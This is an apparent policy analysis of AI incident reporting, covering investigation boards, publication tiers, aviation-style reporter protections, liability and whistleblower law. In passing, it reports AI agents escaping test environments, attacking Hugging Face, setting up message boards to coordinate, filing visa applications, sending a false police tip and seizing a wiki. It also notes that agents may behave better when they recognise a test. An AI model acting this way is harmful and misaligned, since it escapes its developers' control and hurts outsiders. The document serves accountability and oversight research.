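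The board gets much of its expertise from the industry. Airlines and manufacturers send engineers to help establish the facts, but the board excludes their lawyers and leaves the conclusions to its own staff and members. This arrangement creates its own conflict of interest, because the engineers may work for a company that victims' families are suing. Still, it lets a small agency investigate complex machines without employing all the experts it needs.

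*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a similar agency for AI. In the Hugging Face case, such a board could have chosen which period to investigate, traced the agents' actions from May until OpenAI regained control, and examined the safeguards that METR had to leave out. It could also have run the model again under the same conditions, whereas air crash investigators can't repeat a crash. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock the model away, but a board could insist on supervised access.

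The main weakness of an investigation board is that it is slow. The transport board often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and a frontier developer may have replaced its model several times by then. METR published only 28 days after reaching its agreement, partly because the agreement was so narrow. An AI board could issue a short factual report after about a month and address the causes later, as the transport board does.

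### Whether outside investigation should be compulsory

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It also notes that the EU does not require external investigations, even of incidents that developers have reported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR similarly wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work. METR is not a neutral party, since it would be an obvious candidate for this role, though it would not necessarily earn anything from it.

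If investigations were compulsory, investigators wouldn't have to worry about whether a company would invite them back. One objection is that compulsory investigations would give companies another reason not to look for incidents, so the law would again need minimum standards for monitoring.

A more practical objection is that a board could investigate only a small fraction of incidents. If a three-person team needs a month per incident, five teams can complete 60 investigations a year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of episodes in September. Even if there were only 20,000, the board could investigate just 0.3% of them in a year. A workable law would need to set the threshold for a full investigation well above the threshold for a report, and let the board investigate some near misses that looked informative.

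An investigation also takes time from engineers who may still be containing the incident. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions while their own inquiry was under way. An authority could order the company to preserve its logs and models on the first day and send investigators later, once the company had stopped the harm. Developers worry about their trade secrets, but METR saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at OpenAI, which suggests that the rules for what investigators can see can differ from the rules for what they can publish.

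These objections are good reasons to limit how many investigations a law requires, but they don't justify leaving the choice to the developer. Under the current arrangement, the public learned how the agents behaved but not why the safeguards failed to stop them, because OpenAI was willing to let outsiders examine only the agents' behavior.

### Who checks the fixes

An investigation prevents little if nobody acts on its findings. SB 53 does not require developers to report back on what they changed. In the EU, signatories to the Code must describe their response, and the AI Office can demand further measures. Under the White House accord, the internal team checks that the company has fixed any problems, and the board committee is supposed to make sure it does. The external auditor might notice that a fix had failed, but nobody has to tell the government.

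GovAI recommends that developers write a plan to fix each failure and that someone check whether they carried it out. For AI agents, this check could include an experiment. Suppose 2% of agents tried to escape a certain type of test before the fix. If none of 100 agents tries afterwards, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the statistical rule of three, so the fix might have achieved nothing. No attempts among 1,000 agents would lower the upper limit to 0.3%, which would be good evidence of improvement, provided that the agents did not recognise the experiment and behave better because of it.

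Other developers also need to hear about the fix. METR notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too, so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI. But GovAI finds that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. Authorities could pass on some of these lessons. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an agreement to protect it.

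The transport board publishes its recommendations and keeps a public record of whether each recipient has acted on them. The Transportation Department must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal, but the board cannot force it or anyone else to comply. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board urged railways to install systems that automatically stop a train before a crash. Congress did not require them on main routes until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

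## Confidentiality, publication and protection for those who report

Anyone can look up whether a railway followed the transport board's advice, but Californians have no right to read a frontier developer's incident reports. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also keeps the reports from people who could correct them or use them to protect themselves.

### Who may see a report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, along with developers' summaries of internal risk and warnings from employees. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the state's emergency office (Cal OES) or the attorney general may send incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The statute doesn't require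 them to share any reports, though CalMatters writes that legislators and the governor will see the reports in the public's place.

The public will have to rely on a yearly report of anonymised, combined information. An official listing for the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) shows the first report due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027. The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review developers' submissions but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the report could leave out incidents reported only by members of the public.

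The first edition may be nearly empty, because no known agent breakout has clearly met the state's threshold. Readers could mistake that for evidence of a safe year. If the office had received only one or two reports, it would also struggle to keep them anonymous, since readers could match them to whichever company had been in the news.

New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and investigations, and to demand only the information they strictly need. It also sets the terms for sharing information with regulators abroad. But the EU has no blanket exemption like California's. Anyone can ask the Commission for a document. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

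The White House has been even more secretive. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its September plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents involving unreleased models. The White House also intended to keep the plan private, so some of the companies it had consulted were working largely from memory.

### Reasons for keeping reports private

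The first concern companies raise is usually trade secrets. This is fair for a report that explains how a developer trained a model, but many useful facts are not trade secrets. The housing software company could disclose that it had wrongly suspended 300 families with irregular wages without revealing how its model calculates a score.

A detailed account of how an agent escaped a test environment could also help an attacker break into one. That risk is a good reason to delay publication, but seldom a reason to withhold the details forever. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish.

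The most important reason to keep reports confidential is candour, because a company can comply with a reporting law and still disclose very little. If a company expects its report to appear in the press the next day, it will probably write it like a press release. Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect, which is part of why learning and accountability conflict.

### Reasons for publishing them

Outsiders can notice what an authority has missed, as happened with medical devices in the United States. For about two decades, the Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers file summaries of malfunctions in a database that doctors could not see. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that the public database held 84 reports on surgical staplers for 2016 and the hidden one nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The agency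 ended the practice that year and released millions of old reports.

Publication also reaches people neither the company nor the authority can identify. If software suspends payments in 20 cities and one city discovers a fault, claimants in the other 19 have no reason to question their own suspensions until they learn the product's name.

Public attention can also push companies to improve. A 1986 law required American factories to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the reported total fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. But Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared some of the figures with readings from government air monitors and found that, for certain chemicals, the air had not improved as much as the factories' reports implied. Publication had probably led some factories to cut their pollution, but also led others to underreport it. AI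 regulators should expect both effects, and underreporting would be hard to detect without an independent source like the air monitors.

### What a tiered system could release

Most of these reasons apply to particular facts and readers, so an authority can publish part of a report and withhold the rest. Anthropic did something similar in October. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the company told the State Department on a Thursday about the visa applications its model had filed, then on the Friday published an account that did not name the affected systems. This order let the department check its own records before the public knew about the incident.

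A law could make this routine. The periods in the table are illustrative.

| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | The full report, with logs on request | By the legal deadline |
| Victims | What the system did to them and what they should check | At once |
| Other developers and deployers | The weakness and the fix, without the reporting company's name | As soon as a fix exists |
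| Approved researchers | Full reports, minus trade secrets, under a confidentiality agreement | Every three months |
| The public | For harm to outsiders: the product, its maker, the kind of harm, the number of people affected and the fix. For near misses: totals only | Within 90 days |

Under this system, a company would lose its anonymity if its product harmed someone but keep it after a near miss. That seems fair, because victims have a claim to know who harmed them, and a regulator would otherwise be least likely to hear about near misses. But the system would tempt companies to report harm as a near miss, so the authority would have to check a sample of near-miss reports against the logs.

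The other drawback is the staff time needed to prepare up to five versions of each report and make sure that the anonymous ones don't accidentally identify the company. An authority with two reviewers might manage this for 50 reports a year, but not for several thousand.

### How aviation protects pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

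The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because it had no power over pilots and no reason to punish them.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts read the report. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport with confusing runway markings. They may phone the reporter with questions. Then they remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing. They put the anonymous version in a public database.

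The ban on using these reports to punish people does not cover accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of those on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still investigate and put the violation on the pilot's record. It will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, however, as long as the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
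- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The immunity is fairly narrow, but it gives a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude an obvious reason to file a report the same evening. It is enough to bring in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

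It is much harder to show that the reports have made flying safer. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer in the United States since 1976, but airlines also introduced collision-avoidance equipment, better terrain warnings and better training over that time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the reporting system. NASA also warns that its counts do not show how common an error is, because reporting is voluntary.

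There is better evidence that protecting people who report leads to more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most honest mistakes they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of mistakes almost certainly did not rise that much, so most such events must previously have gone unreported.

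### When the reporter is a company

Some features of the aviation reporting system would suit AI developers well, though others would need changes. A developer could report within a short deadline to a body that has no power to punish it, and would lose its protection if it had hidden a crime.

Pilots mainly fear having their licences suspended, and the FAA can promise not to do that. An AI company also fears lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price, which a regulator cannot promise to prevent. Protection from lawsuits would require a statute like the one US hospitals already have. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients suing for malpractice generally cannot obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the medical record. In the housing case, a similar law could protect the engineers' study of why the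 model misread irregular wages, while the families could still use the payment records in court.

"Inadvertent" is also harder to apply to a company. OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face, but it chose to switch off some safety filters for the test. A sensible rule would protect a company from the unforeseen results of a reasonable decision unless it had ignored a warning. Under that rule, OpenAI's protection would depend heavily on what its managers knew after one of its teams noticed in May that models were reaching the open internet.

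The five-year condition would have to be removed. A pilot can fly for decades without a violation, but a developer running millions of agents might have several in a month. It would soon lose its protection and have no legal reason to voluntarily report the next one.

Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline that voluntarily discloses a violation can avoid a fine if it stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the planes for about another week, and an FAA supervisor let it. The public found out in 2008, after two FAA inspectors had taken the case to Congress. The FAA then proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million. Southwest had received leniency for its disclosure without immediately stopping the violation,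 so if AI companies get a similar offer, the fix needs to be checked by someone other than the official who accepted the report.

### The White House's offer to companies

The Trump administration has relied on the threat of liability to keep AI developers careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The president's task force relied on a similar threat in its October demand for disclosure. But the threat also gives a company that expects a lawsuit a reason to withhold information.

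In November there were signs of a softer approach. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), members met on 12 November and discussed options for letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but Reuters mentions no limit on those developers' liability. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Reuters is more reliable, because Emergent contradicts itself on the date of the meeting.

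The White House took a firmer step on 7 December, when it sent agencies a memo on cybersecurity. Agencies must "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities and incidents and encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the flaws they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to find ways to ease liability, so a company that reports an incident this winter can't yet count on any protection.

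Even when the protection exists, it may not suit incidents in which an AI agent is at fault. Hugging Face could benefit as the victim of an intrusion, and OpenAI might benefit as its source. The protection is less clearly suited to the visa applications, because the model used a public form and compromised no system. Federal agencies can also relax only their own enforcement, so they can't promise that California's attorney general or a victim won't sue.

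Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. This is another reason the value of any protection is uncertain, and a company's lawyers may advise silence simply because they can't estimate what an admission would cost.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share certain data on digital threats. Reuters described it in November as due to expire in December, but Stan writes that its protections had already lapsed in January. If Congress lets the law expire, the memo could only partly replace it.

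### What prosecutors will give credit for

The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December offers a modest reward for disclosure. It tells federal prosecutors how to judge a company's compliance program when they investigate a crime involving AI. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively", according to the text quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Such a finding can help a company avoid charges or get a better settlement, but it doesn't grant immunity.

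The guidance should also ease some fears about reporting candidly. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and under most statutes a prosecutor's finding that a company's controls were deficient does not prove criminal intent. A company that admits its monitoring failed has therefore not necessarily admitted a crime. However, the department can also bring civil cases (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

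The part on records may prove more useful than the part on self-reporting. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company can give a reliable account of what its staff and its AI system did. If the company chose to have its AI supplier store no prompts or outputs, they are to ask whether that was reasonable given the risks. A company can therefore no longer assume that having no records will protect it, which slightly weakens the incentive not to look for problems.

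But the guidance creates no new legal duties, and it will matter only where there might be a crime. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the takeover of the German wiki probably involved no crime, since nobody at either company seems to have intended them. The guidance therefore changes little for a company deciding whether to disclose an incident like those.

### Protection for employees

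Employees may know about an incident long before their company reports it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for raising concerns, or from using a contract or policy to stop them. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

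Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic from a test would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, but a near miss often breaks no law. SB 53's grounds for protection are also narrow. A safety researcher worried about a false tip to the police would struggle to argue that it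 posed a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows another limit. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

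The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

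The public record does not establish who is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff tell outsiders, even those it has invited in, but it can also use such rules to get rid of critics. Judging whether OpenAI did so would require the messages to METR, the exact rules, and evidence of how the company had treated similar breaches.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so disclosures to METR are not protected. If the researchers had raised the same concerns with their managers, those reports could be protected. Once the researchers showed a link between the reports and their dismissals, OpenAI would face the demanding standard of proof.

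This gap matters more as governments rely on outside evaluators. When the Department of Justice (2026) issued its guidance, one of the officials responsible urged companies to "welcome independent testing". Evaluators learn much of what they know from a developer's staff, who will say less if they could lose their jobs for talking. California could add evaluators that a developer has engaged to the list of people an employee may safely tell, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

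The EU's protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, whatever their role. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and can go to the press if the authority fails to act in time or they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reports a model's escape from a test environment is protected only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies to the test.
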